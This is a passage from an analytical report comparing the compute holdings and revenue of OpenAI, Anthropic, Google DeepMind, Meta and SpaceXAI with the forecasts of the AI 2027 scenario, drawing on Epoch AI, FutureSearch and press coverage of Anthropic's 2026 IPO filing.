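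An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere, so Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e in total is plausible.

The estimate for SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it) is the most certain of the five, because the company has disclosed the chip counts of the two data centres near Memphis that hold most of its compute.

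### Shares at the end of 2025

The medians and intervals below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each of the last three columns shows the medians as a share of a different possible world total.

| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of 12M | Share of 16M | Share of 20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 13% | 10% | 8% |
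| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 51% | 38% | 31% |

The middle column is the best guess. The 20 million column compares running chips with all the chips ever sold, so its shares are minimums. The 12 million column probably overstates the shares, because a two-quarter delay would also mean that Google had fewer chips running and OpenAI had fewer of the newest ones. Under Epoch AI's ranges for these effects, OpenAI would have had about 1.45 million H100e and DeepMind about 1.25 million, or 12 and 10 per cent of the world's compute.

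OpenAI's estimated compute was 1.10 times DeepMind's (1.74 to 1.58), but DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and about as likely to be a given percentage too high as too low, the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is about 60 per cent, and the chance that it had at least twice as much is 3 or 4 per cent. Epoch AI warns against comparing intervals that share a source of error, but most of the inputs here are different, because the estimate for OpenAI starts from its electricity and the one for DeepMind mostly from Google's own chips.

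Dean also expected a ratio near one at this stage. His figures for the leading lab around the end of 2025 were 1.6 million H100e and 9 per cent of the world's compute, slightly below OpenAI's 1.74 million and 11 per cent.

The story itself used a higher figure for OpenBrain, 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, which is above the top of OpenAI's interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland's power estimate of 2 GW almost matched OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But they overestimated compute per gigawatt, at 1.25 million H100e instead of about 0.9 million, because much of OpenAI's fleet was still older chips.

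The estimates for the end of 2024 are less certain, but they roughly indicate which labs were gaining on OpenAI. The next table shows OpenAI's compute divided by each competitor's, beside Dean's forecast.

| Competitor | Epoch AI, end of 2024 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Dean's forecast, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 1.6 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
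| SpaceXAI | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

OpenAI moved ahead of DeepMind roughly as Dean forecast, while SpaceXAI fell further behind instead of catching up. Over the year OpenAI's share of the five labs' combined compute rose from 26 to 28 per cent. Dean expected it to reach 31 per cent by 2027.

Part of Anthropic's apparent gain on OpenAI in compute from 2024 to 2025 may come from a change in method. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 compute from spending and its 2025 compute from power. Anthropic spent about two-fifths as much on compute as OpenAI in both years.

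### How long the labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI could increase its compute more than fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled, because the labs started with a small part of the total. Epoch AI worked out how long this could last. Suppose two labs together use 20 per cent of the world's compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Suppose also that they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3, or a third, each year:

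share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

At this pace, the share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80. It would pass 100 per cent about seven months into the sixth year, so the pace can't last that long. If all five labs grew this fast, their combined share would rise from 38 per cent to 100 per cent in a little over three years.

From then on, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the world's stock, and therefore the output of new chips, would have to quadruple every year too. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so spending on them would have to triple annually, whereas the hyperscalers' spending grew by about 70 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI thinks tripling would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

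Slower growth in compute would not stop AI progress. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and researchers could keep improving models with a fixed amount of compute. But a lab could no longer grow by using the industry's spare capacity, and any further gain in its share would have to come out of another large developer's share.

The growth rates in this calculation are uncertain because they rest on about two years of data, which Epoch AI says is too little to establish a trend. OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown. It expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year, down from three times.

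### The two labs' share of new capacity

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 per cent of the compute that comes online in 2026. Based on contracts they have already signed, he expects them to take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027 and to be taking half of all new compute by the end of that year. He counts the servers on which Amazon runs Anthropic's models as Anthropic's. He gave these estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

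Patel expects the world to add about 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. The two labs started 2026 with just under 4 GW between them, and he says each will end the year with more than 5 GW. If each ended it with exactly 5 GW, they would have taken only about a fifth of the year's new capacity. To take 30 per cent, each would need to end the year with about 6.5 GW, which is consistent with his remark that their compute is growing three- to fourfold.

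His claims about new capacity do not imply that the labs will have most of the world's compute by 2028. The labs' share of the total stock is an average of their shares of each year's additions, weighted by how much compute was added. Recent years count for more because newer chips do more work per watt, but the average cannot exceed the labs' highest share in any one year. If the labs take 30 per cent of new compute in 2026, 45 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2028, they will still have less than half of the stock at the end of 2028, unless their chips are much better than others bought in the same year. To have more than half, they would need about 70 per cent of the compute added worldwide in 2028.

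Patel himself doubts that the labs can get 70 per cent of the world's compute at anything like current prices. He puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and says that almost anyone can now cover that by running a free Chinese model and selling access to it. To get 70 per cent, the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, and Google, Meta and Amazon would have to be willing to sell that much compute. He also says that the labs' ability to outbid others depends on releasing their best models, and that safety concerns were already keeping some of those models off the market.

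He does not expect chip factories to solve the problem quickly. He says that Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines, recently raised its planned output to enough mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030. He thinks demand would justify more, but high prices at the labs take years to affect suppliers that far down the supply chain.

OpenAI's figures are lower than Patel's. His percentages imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 17 to 19 GW at the end of 2027, well above OpenAI's "low double-digit" target. In the memo that Kim obtained, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW a year later, and described its own position to investors as "materially ahead and widening".

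Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI predicted. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the second, for $1.25 billion a month. Adding the first data centre alone to Anthropic's end-2025 median would reduce OpenAI's lead from 1.5 times Anthropic's compute to 1.2 times. Earlier in the year Patel said it would be "really tough" for Anthropic to get well above 5 GW by December, but he later put both labs above that level. Epoch AI has not published a forecast for the end of 2026, but if Patel is right, the two labs' share of the world's compute is rising and the gap between them is shrinking.

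## Revenue growth: what the scenarios assumed and what the labs earned

In AI 2027, much of the money OpenBrain uses to rent a fifth of the world's compute comes from customers. Dean's compute supplement puts the leading lab's revenue at $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Revenue grows 35-fold in three years, and the annual multiple falls only from 3.5 in 2025 to 3.1 in 2027. The 2024 figure was close to OpenAI's actual revenue of $3.7 billion. The other three were forecasts when Dean published them in April 2025.

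### The case for $100 billion by mid-2027

FutureSearch estimated where such revenue might come from in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, which projects that OpenAI's revenue run rate will grow from about $7 billion in early 2025 to about $100 billion in June 2027.

| Source of revenue | Run rate, early 2025 | Run rate, mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8 times |
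| Business software and assistants | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6 times |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125 times |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3 times |

Agents are AI systems that carry out a job with little supervision. FutureSearch expected them to bring in two-thirds of total revenue by working as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts, software engineers and researchers. It expected everything else to bring in $32 billion.

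The text accompanying the table gives the total as $99 billion, $4.5 billion more than the sum of the rows. The difference may be API sales, where other companies pay to use the models in their own software, because the table has no row for them. FutureSearch considered API sales but rejected them as a major source of growth. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, which depends almost entirely on agents.

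According to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), basic agents might cost up to $2,000 a month and software development agents $10,000. At $10,000 a month, $62.6 billion a year would pay for about 520,000 agents, and at $2,000 it would pay for 2.6 million. Neither number is large compared with the world's office workforce, so the forecast depends on whether the agents are good enough to be worth the price.

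FutureSearch also argued from history that OpenAI could grow from $1 billion of revenue to $100 billion in 4 years, from 2023 to 2027. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. The time has fallen by about 40 per cent a decade, and FutureSearch thought OpenAI could continue the trend. But if Microsoft's 28 years shrink at that rate, a company that passed $1 billion in 2023 needs about 5 years, which means 2028. The list also leaves out every company that never reached $100 billion, so it gives some idea of how fast the quickest company might grow, but no reason to think that OpenAI would be that company.

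In May 2025, FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80 per cent range of $11 billion to $70 billion. That range implies less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching $100 billion. The median forecast included $3.7 billion from agents and no AI software engineers.

### The objections in 2025

Some readers of AI 2027 thought its revenue path was implausible. One critic on the forum where Dean defended it pointed out that FutureSearch's model had estimated 27 million paying ChatGPT subscribers for April 2025, the only period anyone could yet check, when the real number was 20 million. The critic also doubted that OpenBrain could turn a lead of 3 to 9 months into a large share of business customers, because big software contracts often take longer than that to negotiate. The managers who choose software may not use it themselves, and they tend to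 prefer a familiar supplier to a slightly better product.

Dean replied that the exact breakdown mattered less than the general argument about prices and numbers of subscribers. He repeated that the path assumes AI as capable as the scenario describes, and that OpenBrain stands for whichever lab earns most. The critic had already assumed those capabilities and disagreed mostly about timing, expecting companies to take longer to buy the AI.

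The revenue forecast is easier to meet because OpenBrain is defined as the highest earner, so any of several labs could meet it. But this also makes the forecast weaker evidence that one lab will dominate. A different lab could earn the most each year, and a lab that leads for only a year cannot build up the advantage that the scenario gives OpenBrain.

In October 2025 OpenAI was projecting revenue of $13 billion for the year, growing by factors of 2.3, 2 and 1.6 over the next three years to about $100 billion in 2028. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* reported that no company had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The fastest American companies of the past fifty years, Tesla and Meta, each took seven years, and ByteDance took five. Dean's path from $14 billion to $140 billion takes two years.

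Revenue growth often stops well short of $100 billion. Epoch AI found four American companies whose revenue had grown from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Moderna, Uber and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion. Very few companies with revenue above $10 billion had doubled it in a single year. Nvidia had done so twice, but revenue at Cheniere and the drug maker Gilead levelled off and fell after doubling once.

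Epoch AI also estimated whether there was enough demand. Work that people can do remotely makes up about a fifth of the $110 trillion world economy. Epoch assumed that AI could make this work 10 per cent more productive and that OpenAI could capture a tenth of the gain, or about $220 billion a year. On these rough assumptions, the market was big enough for OpenAI's plan, and the difficulty was reaching it in three years.

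### What the two labs earned

Neither lab published accounts until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Its shares began trading in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly statements for 2026 are unaudited.

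OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and does not expect to list before 2027. Its figures still come from what it tells investors and what those investors tell journalists, so they deserve less confidence than Anthropic's.

The first table compares booked revenue with Dean's forecast for the leading lab. Anthropic's annual figures come from the Financial Express article *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

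| Booked revenue, $ billion | Dean's leader | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 2025 | 14 | about 13 | 4.6 |
| 2026, second quarter | – | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| 2026, third quarter | – | 10 | 17.0 |
| 2026, full year | 45 | about 35 (its own forecast) | over 50 (if the fourth quarter beats the third) |
| 2027 | 140 | – | – |

The 2025 figure for OpenAI is the company's own projection from that autumn. It is consistent with PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, which puts OpenAI's revenue for the year at nearly three times Anthropic's. The 2026 forecast comes from a Bloomberg report that 董 summarizes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*.

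The second table shows run rates. Most of the early figures come from the Epoch AI article *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

| Run rate, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 6 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | over 20 | 9 |
| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 |
| End of September 2026 | almost 50 | about 71 |
| End of October 2026 | – | about 81 |

OpenAI's revenue stayed close to Dean's projection in 2025, but if the company's forecast is right, it will finish 2026 about $10 billion below his projection. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and would pass $50 billion for the year even if its revenue stopped growing in the fourth quarter. Dean expected the leading lab to end 2026 with a revenue run rate of $50 billion. OpenAI had nearly reached that rate by September, and Anthropic was well past it by July.

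At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about twice the revenue it had booked that year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot, and a holiday can lower it. No outside firm has verified the $81 billion run rate.

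Some of the revenue may also disappear. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That would be about $2 billion in the first nine months. These customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers, so Anthropic may be earning money by helping its competitors catch up.

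### Why OpenAI had two run rates

In late September 2026, several news outlets, including Axios, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue run rate was near $70 billion. Two weeks later, Axios revised the figure to $50 billion (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The Financial Times had seen investor documents showing a run rate of almost $50 billion for September. The newspaper attributed the gap mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's, according to Ghosh (*OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*).

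Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* describes how investors arrived at $70 billion. They started with a run rate of $40 billion in August and added the 70 per cent revenue growth that OpenAI had reported to them. But FutureSearch describes the 70 per cent as growth over the whole third quarter. A run rate that reached $50 billion after growing 70 per cent must have started at about $29 billion in June. If the $40 billion was right for August, it already included much of the quarter's growth, and the investors counted that growth twice.

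OpenAI's booked revenue supports the lower figure. It earned $10 billion in the third quarter. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves an average of $2.9 billion a month for July and August. That fits rapid growth from the second quarter's average of $2.2 billion a month. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and an average of only $2.1 billion in July and August, so monthly sales would have had to fall slightly and then nearly triple in September.

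OpenAI expects to end the year at an annualized run rate of $70 billion or more, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast of $35 billion in booked revenue for the year. The second and third quarters account for $16.7 billion of the booked forecast. OpenAI began the year at a run rate above $20 billion, so the first quarter probably brought in at least $5 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for the fourth quarter, slightly more than a steady run rate of $50 billion would produce. The booked forecast may be cautious, or the $70 billion may use a broader definition of revenue. Partly because of this uncertainty, FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be*, from late 2026, forecasts a year-end run rate between $63 billion and $68 billion.

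### How the labs count sales through cloud companies

Anthropic counts as revenue everything that customers spend on its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, and treats the cloud companies' share as a cost, which accountants call the gross method. OpenAI uses the net method, counting only the part of customers' spending that Microsoft passes on. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable if a company uses it consistently.

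The difference in accounting method makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but it is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, so a change of method would have to remove about 41 per cent of Anthropic's revenue to make them equal. Bloomberg reported that investors tried to convert the figures and concluded that they didn't have enough information.

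According to a September headline from the outlet that published 董's article, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google, which take 16 cents in the dollar. These figures are a rough guide. Even if the clouds took 16 cents of every dollar Anthropic earned, its third-quarter revenue would be about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's. But if the 47 per cent is all cloud sales and none of it counted, Anthropic's revenue would be about $9 billion, slightly below OpenAI's.

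For this report's question, comparing revenue after subtracting the clouds' cut is better, because the rest is available to Anthropic. But Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, so a dollar it books from them leaves less for research than a dollar from Microsoft left OpenAI before 2026.

### Where the money came from

You and Bye connect the acceleration in 2026 to coding agents, which can write and correct software with little help. They think these agents became good enough for widespread use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the next quarter. In its prospectus, the company credits business demand and products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and Claude Cowork, which does other office tasks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated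 deficit*.

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In September 2026, its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Its total revenue over the previous twelve months had risen about 13-fold. If the two measures are comparable, customers it had a year earlier accounted for roughly two-thirds of its revenue.

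Such revenue can also shrink quickly. Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending without cancelling a contract, and the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many could also move work to a competitor, as *Customers who use several AI providers* explains.

ChatGPT subscriptions made up about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025, and by autumn 2026 the company had about 100 million paying customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). FutureSearch's median forecast, which critics had thought too high, was 62 million by mid-2027. But OpenAI's recent growth came mostly from businesses. FutureSearch says that consumer revenue rose only 20 per cent in the third quarter while business revenue doubled. If both figures describe booked revenue, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion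 to $4.9 billion, or half the total. OpenAI's president has since said that businesses provide most of its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

FutureSearch was right in 2025 that $100 billion in revenue would require agents, but wrong about how labs would sell them. It expected customers to pay a monthly price for an artificial worker and forecast little growth in API sales. Much of the spending on agents is instead billed by usage, and coding took off well before other kinds of work. FutureSearch's median forecast had no AI software engineers before mid-2027, so it missed the largest source of growth.

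Dean defended his revenue path by arguing that the labs could earn this much if AI improved as fast as in the scenario. In 2025 AI progressed at about 65 per cent of that speed by the AI Futures Project's measure, but OpenAI's revenue was about 93 per cent of Dean's forecast for the leader. In 2026 the leader's revenue exceeded his forecast. Customers were willing to pay for less capable systems than he had assumed, so revenue is weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario than it might seem. You and Bye mention that the AI Futures Project has since proposed a model relating AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

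### Two labs with similar growth

Dean's first premise, that the leader's revenue grows several-fold a year, has held up. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. Other specialist developers, including the Chinese labs, were each below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Google isn't comparable because its AI revenue is part of a much larger business.

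OpenAI earned nearly ten times as much as Anthropic in 2024 and just under three times as much in 2025. But in the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, before any adjustment for cloud sales. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that Anthropic's run rate would overtake OpenAI's around August 2026, at about $43 billion. The two run rates were already close at the end of March, when they totaled about $55 billion.

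Anthropic took the lead in revenue with less compute than OpenAI, which had about 1.5 times as much at the end of 2025 and had spent more than twice as much on cloud computing that year. In AI 2027, more compute leads to better models, which bring in revenue that buys more compute. Anthropic overtook a lab with more compute by selling a product that businesses wanted, so a lab with more compute cannot count on having more revenue a few months later.

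Anthropic has not pulled steadily away from OpenAI since then. Gulf News reports in *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from over 140 per cent to about 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, while OpenAI's reached nearly 50 per cent. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had released new models and cut its prices to win business customers. Both labs were then growing at almost the same rate from different revenue levels, so the gap in dollars was widening but the ratio was stable.

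Anthropic's run rate rose by 14 per cent in October, reaching $81 billion on the 31st. Some investors had earlier cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. OpenAI has not published an October figure.

### What the labs expect next

The labs' revenue forecasts for 2026 now look too low, especially Anthropic's. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold and Anthropic for 4-fold or less. OpenAI now expects about 2.7-fold growth, and Anthropic's revenue will have grown about 11-fold if it books $50 billion.

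OpenAI told investors in early 2026 that its revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). To get there from $35 billion in 2026, its revenue must multiply by about 1.7 each year. That pace would bring it to about $100 billion in 2028, the same figure as in its 2025 projection. Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, which requires its 2026 revenue of $50 billion to $54 billion to multiply by about 1.9 each year. On these projections, Anthropic's revenue in 2028 would be nearly twice OpenAI's, before adjusting for cloud sales.

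OpenAI's projections may already be out of date. If its run rate reaches $70 billion by December 2026, it would need to grow by less than half over the following year and a half to reach $100 billion. In its late-2026 forecast, FutureSearch expects OpenAI to have a run rate of about $95 billion by June 2027, with an 80 per cent range of $64 billion to $144.5 billion. The $95 billion median is almost the same as the total in FutureSearch's 2025 table, which it considered very unlikely at the time. FutureSearch partly justifies the new median by citing a nearly identical question with the same answer, which adds little independent evidence.

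Anthropic would reach $100 billion if it grew by less than a quarter from October's level. Dean's figure of $140 billion for 2027 is harder to reach, because Anthropic would have to book that amount over the whole year. Starting from $50 billion to $54 billion, its revenue would have to multiply by about 2.6 to 2.8. If revenue grew steadily towards Anthropic's own 2028 target, it would reach only about $100 billion in 2027, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

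You and Bye suggest two ways to interpret the growth of 2026. Coding agents may have caused a single jump, as the launch of ChatGPT did. OpenAI's revenue growth then fell from more than tenfold in 2023 to about threefold in 2024, and a similar slowdown now would leave the two labs competing for a market that grows more slowly. Alternatively, each improvement in AI may open another market, with office work outside coding as the obvious next one. Each lab, and any competitor with a better product, would then have repeated chances to take the lead.

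## How much a lab can spend on compute from what it earns

In 2026 Anthropic's customers paid it more than Dean had forecast for his leading lab. How much compute that money can buy depends on the lab's other bills and on how much investors add. In any period, a lab's budget has to balance:

compute spending + other costs = revenue + outside capital

Other costs include staff, marketing and the fees that cloud companies charge for selling the lab's models. Outside capital here means money from investors and lenders that the lab spends in the period, so it excludes money the lab raises but keeps in the bank. If revenue exceeds total costs, outside capital is negative and the lab is saving.

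Compute spending has two parts. Inference for customers brings in revenue straight away, and its cost rises with use. Ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, which is why labs limit heavy users who pay a flat monthly fee. The rest goes on research, training and the staff's own use of the models, and earns nothing until a better model goes on sale. The revenue a lab gets for each dollar of compute is therefore a product of two numbers:

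revenue per compute dollar = share of compute spending that serves customers × revenue per dollar spent serving them

If a lab's revenue per dollar of compute is above $1, customers cover the whole compute bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue. The lab earns $3 for each dollar spent on serving customers and $1.50 for each dollar of total compute, so it has $50 billion left after paying for compute.

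### AI 2027's leader nearly pays its own way

Dean gives different figures for the leading lab's compute spending in two tables, one on how the lab divides its compute and one on its finances.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute, finance table | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Compute, allocation table | 5.4 | 12.5 | 30 | 120 |
| Revenue minus compute, finance table | −2 | −2 | +5 | +40 |
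| Revenue minus compute, allocation table | −1.4 | +1.5 | +15 | +20 |

The two compute rows add up to nearly the same amount over the four years, $162 billion and $168 billion, but the yearly figures differ. The allocation table is the odder of the two because its spending per H100e rises from $7,500 in 2026 to $11,200 in 2027, although Dean assumes elsewhere that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. In the finance table, the cost falls slightly, from $10,000 to $9,300. The finance table's $40 billion for 2026 also looks closer to the truth than the allocation table's $30 billion, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI.

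In both tables, revenue exceeds compute costs in 2026 and 2027. In the scenario's text, compute costs slightly exceed revenue in 2026, at $40 billion against $35 billion. Under either set of figures, the lab needs little outside money to rent its chips.

But the supplement has no row for costs other than compute. At Anthropic, these were about a third of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, excluding a $2 billion noncash charge. If the leading lab in Dean's scenario spent the same share on them, it could spend about $30 billion of its own revenue on compute in 2026 and $93 billion in 2027. The 2027 amount would cover most of that year's compute bill in the finance table but fall $27 billion short of the bill in the allocation table.

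The leader also spends about $90 billion on its own data centres by the end of 2027. Over 2026 and 2027 it earns $185 billion and, according to the finance table, pays $140 billion for compute. Its other costs come to about $62 billion if they are in the same proportion as Anthropic's. That leaves it $17 billion short before it builds any data centres, so it needs roughly $100 billion in outside funding over the two years, or somewhat less if Dean's cost rows already include part of the data centres. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than that in a single month.

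### More revenue from each chip

The surplus in 2027 depends on customers paying much more for each chip that serves them. In the allocation table, the share of compute that serves customers falls from 33 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, and then from 20 per cent to 13 per cent during 2027.

In 2026 the lab uses 4 million H100e on average, so about 1.1 million serve customers, and $45 billion of revenue comes to about $40,000 per serving chip. In 2027 an average of 1.8 million serve customers, and revenue of $140 billion is about $78,000 per chip. Revenue per chip has to be highest in the last quarter, because the number of serving chips falls from about 2.2 million to just under 2 million while sales keep growing. If revenue grows at a steady rate through the year, each serving chip earns roughly $105,000 a year by then.

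Dean notes that the compute serving customers rises from 75,000 H100e in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, roughly in proportion to revenue. That is fair over the three years as a whole. But in his figures, revenue per serving chip falls slightly between 2024 and 2026, so all of its increase has to come in 2027, when the lab stops selling its best work.

The same assumption can be expressed as a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The finance table implies a margin of about 75 per cent in 2026, and both tables imply at least 86 per cent in 2027. Anthropic's filing makes these margins look less far-fetched than they did when Dean wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company kept 12 cents of each dollar after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents in the first half of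 2026. Subtracting marketing costs and fees to cloud partners reduces the 85 cents to 66. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate a margin of 40 per cent for 2025 as a whole.

Anthropic's division of its compute is also close to Dean's. Paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later, with up to 7 per cent more going on free access. Dean's figure for 2026 was 28 per cent. The labs' own staff also use more and more of the models' output. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

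Anthropic began 2026 with about 1.2 million H100e. If 27 per cent of its chips were serving customers and the fleet did not grow by June, each serving H100e earned about $100,000 a year. If the fleet doubled by June, each earned closer to $70,000. Anthropic was therefore probably already earning about as much per chip in early 2026 as the leading lab in Dean's scenario does in 2027.

It did so during a shortage, though. Anthropic says in the filing that demand for its models consistently exceeded the compute it had. A seller in that position has little reason to cut prices, but rivals with spare chips would have more. A competitor with an equally good model, paying $10,000 a year for an H100e, could charge half of what Dean's leader charges in 2027 and still keep about three-quarters of its revenue after serving costs.

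Amodei has an answer to this. He told Dwarkesh Patel that only a few firms sell models of this quality, that the models differ from one another, and that the market will therefore settle into what economists call a Cournot equilibrium. In that model each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and prices stay above cost. With *n* identical firms, the margin is:

margin = 1 / (*n* × elasticity)

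Elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. For three firms to earn a margin of 86 per cent, it would have to be about 0.4. If it were 1, the margin would be 33 per cent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a market in which total spending keeps rising because use grows faster than costs fall. That suggests an elasticity above 1, although some of the extra use surely came from better models. Amodei's argument therefore supports a healthy margin, but gives little support for one of 86 per cent once chips are no longer scarce.

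The best argument for Dean's figure is that the shortage will continue because every lab wants its chips for research. A rival that undercuts OpenBrain by moving chips from research to serving customers slows its own next model. That may deter a lab that is close behind and still hopes to win, but a lab far behind has more to gain from taking OpenBrain's customers than from research.

Falling prices have done little harm so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, or 3 to 4 per cent of the quarter's sales. Anthropic says its September models are cheaper to use partly because they run more efficiently, and that it protected its margins.

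### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

The table sets the labs' budgets beside Dean's, using his finance table for compute.

| | Revenue, $ billion | Compute, $ billion | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's leader, 2025 | 14 | 16 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 6.8–7.3 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Dean's leader, 2026 | 45 | 40 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (plan) | about 35 | about 50 | 0.7 |
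| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | about 19 | 1.8 |
| Dean's leader, 2027 | 140 | 100 | 1.4 |

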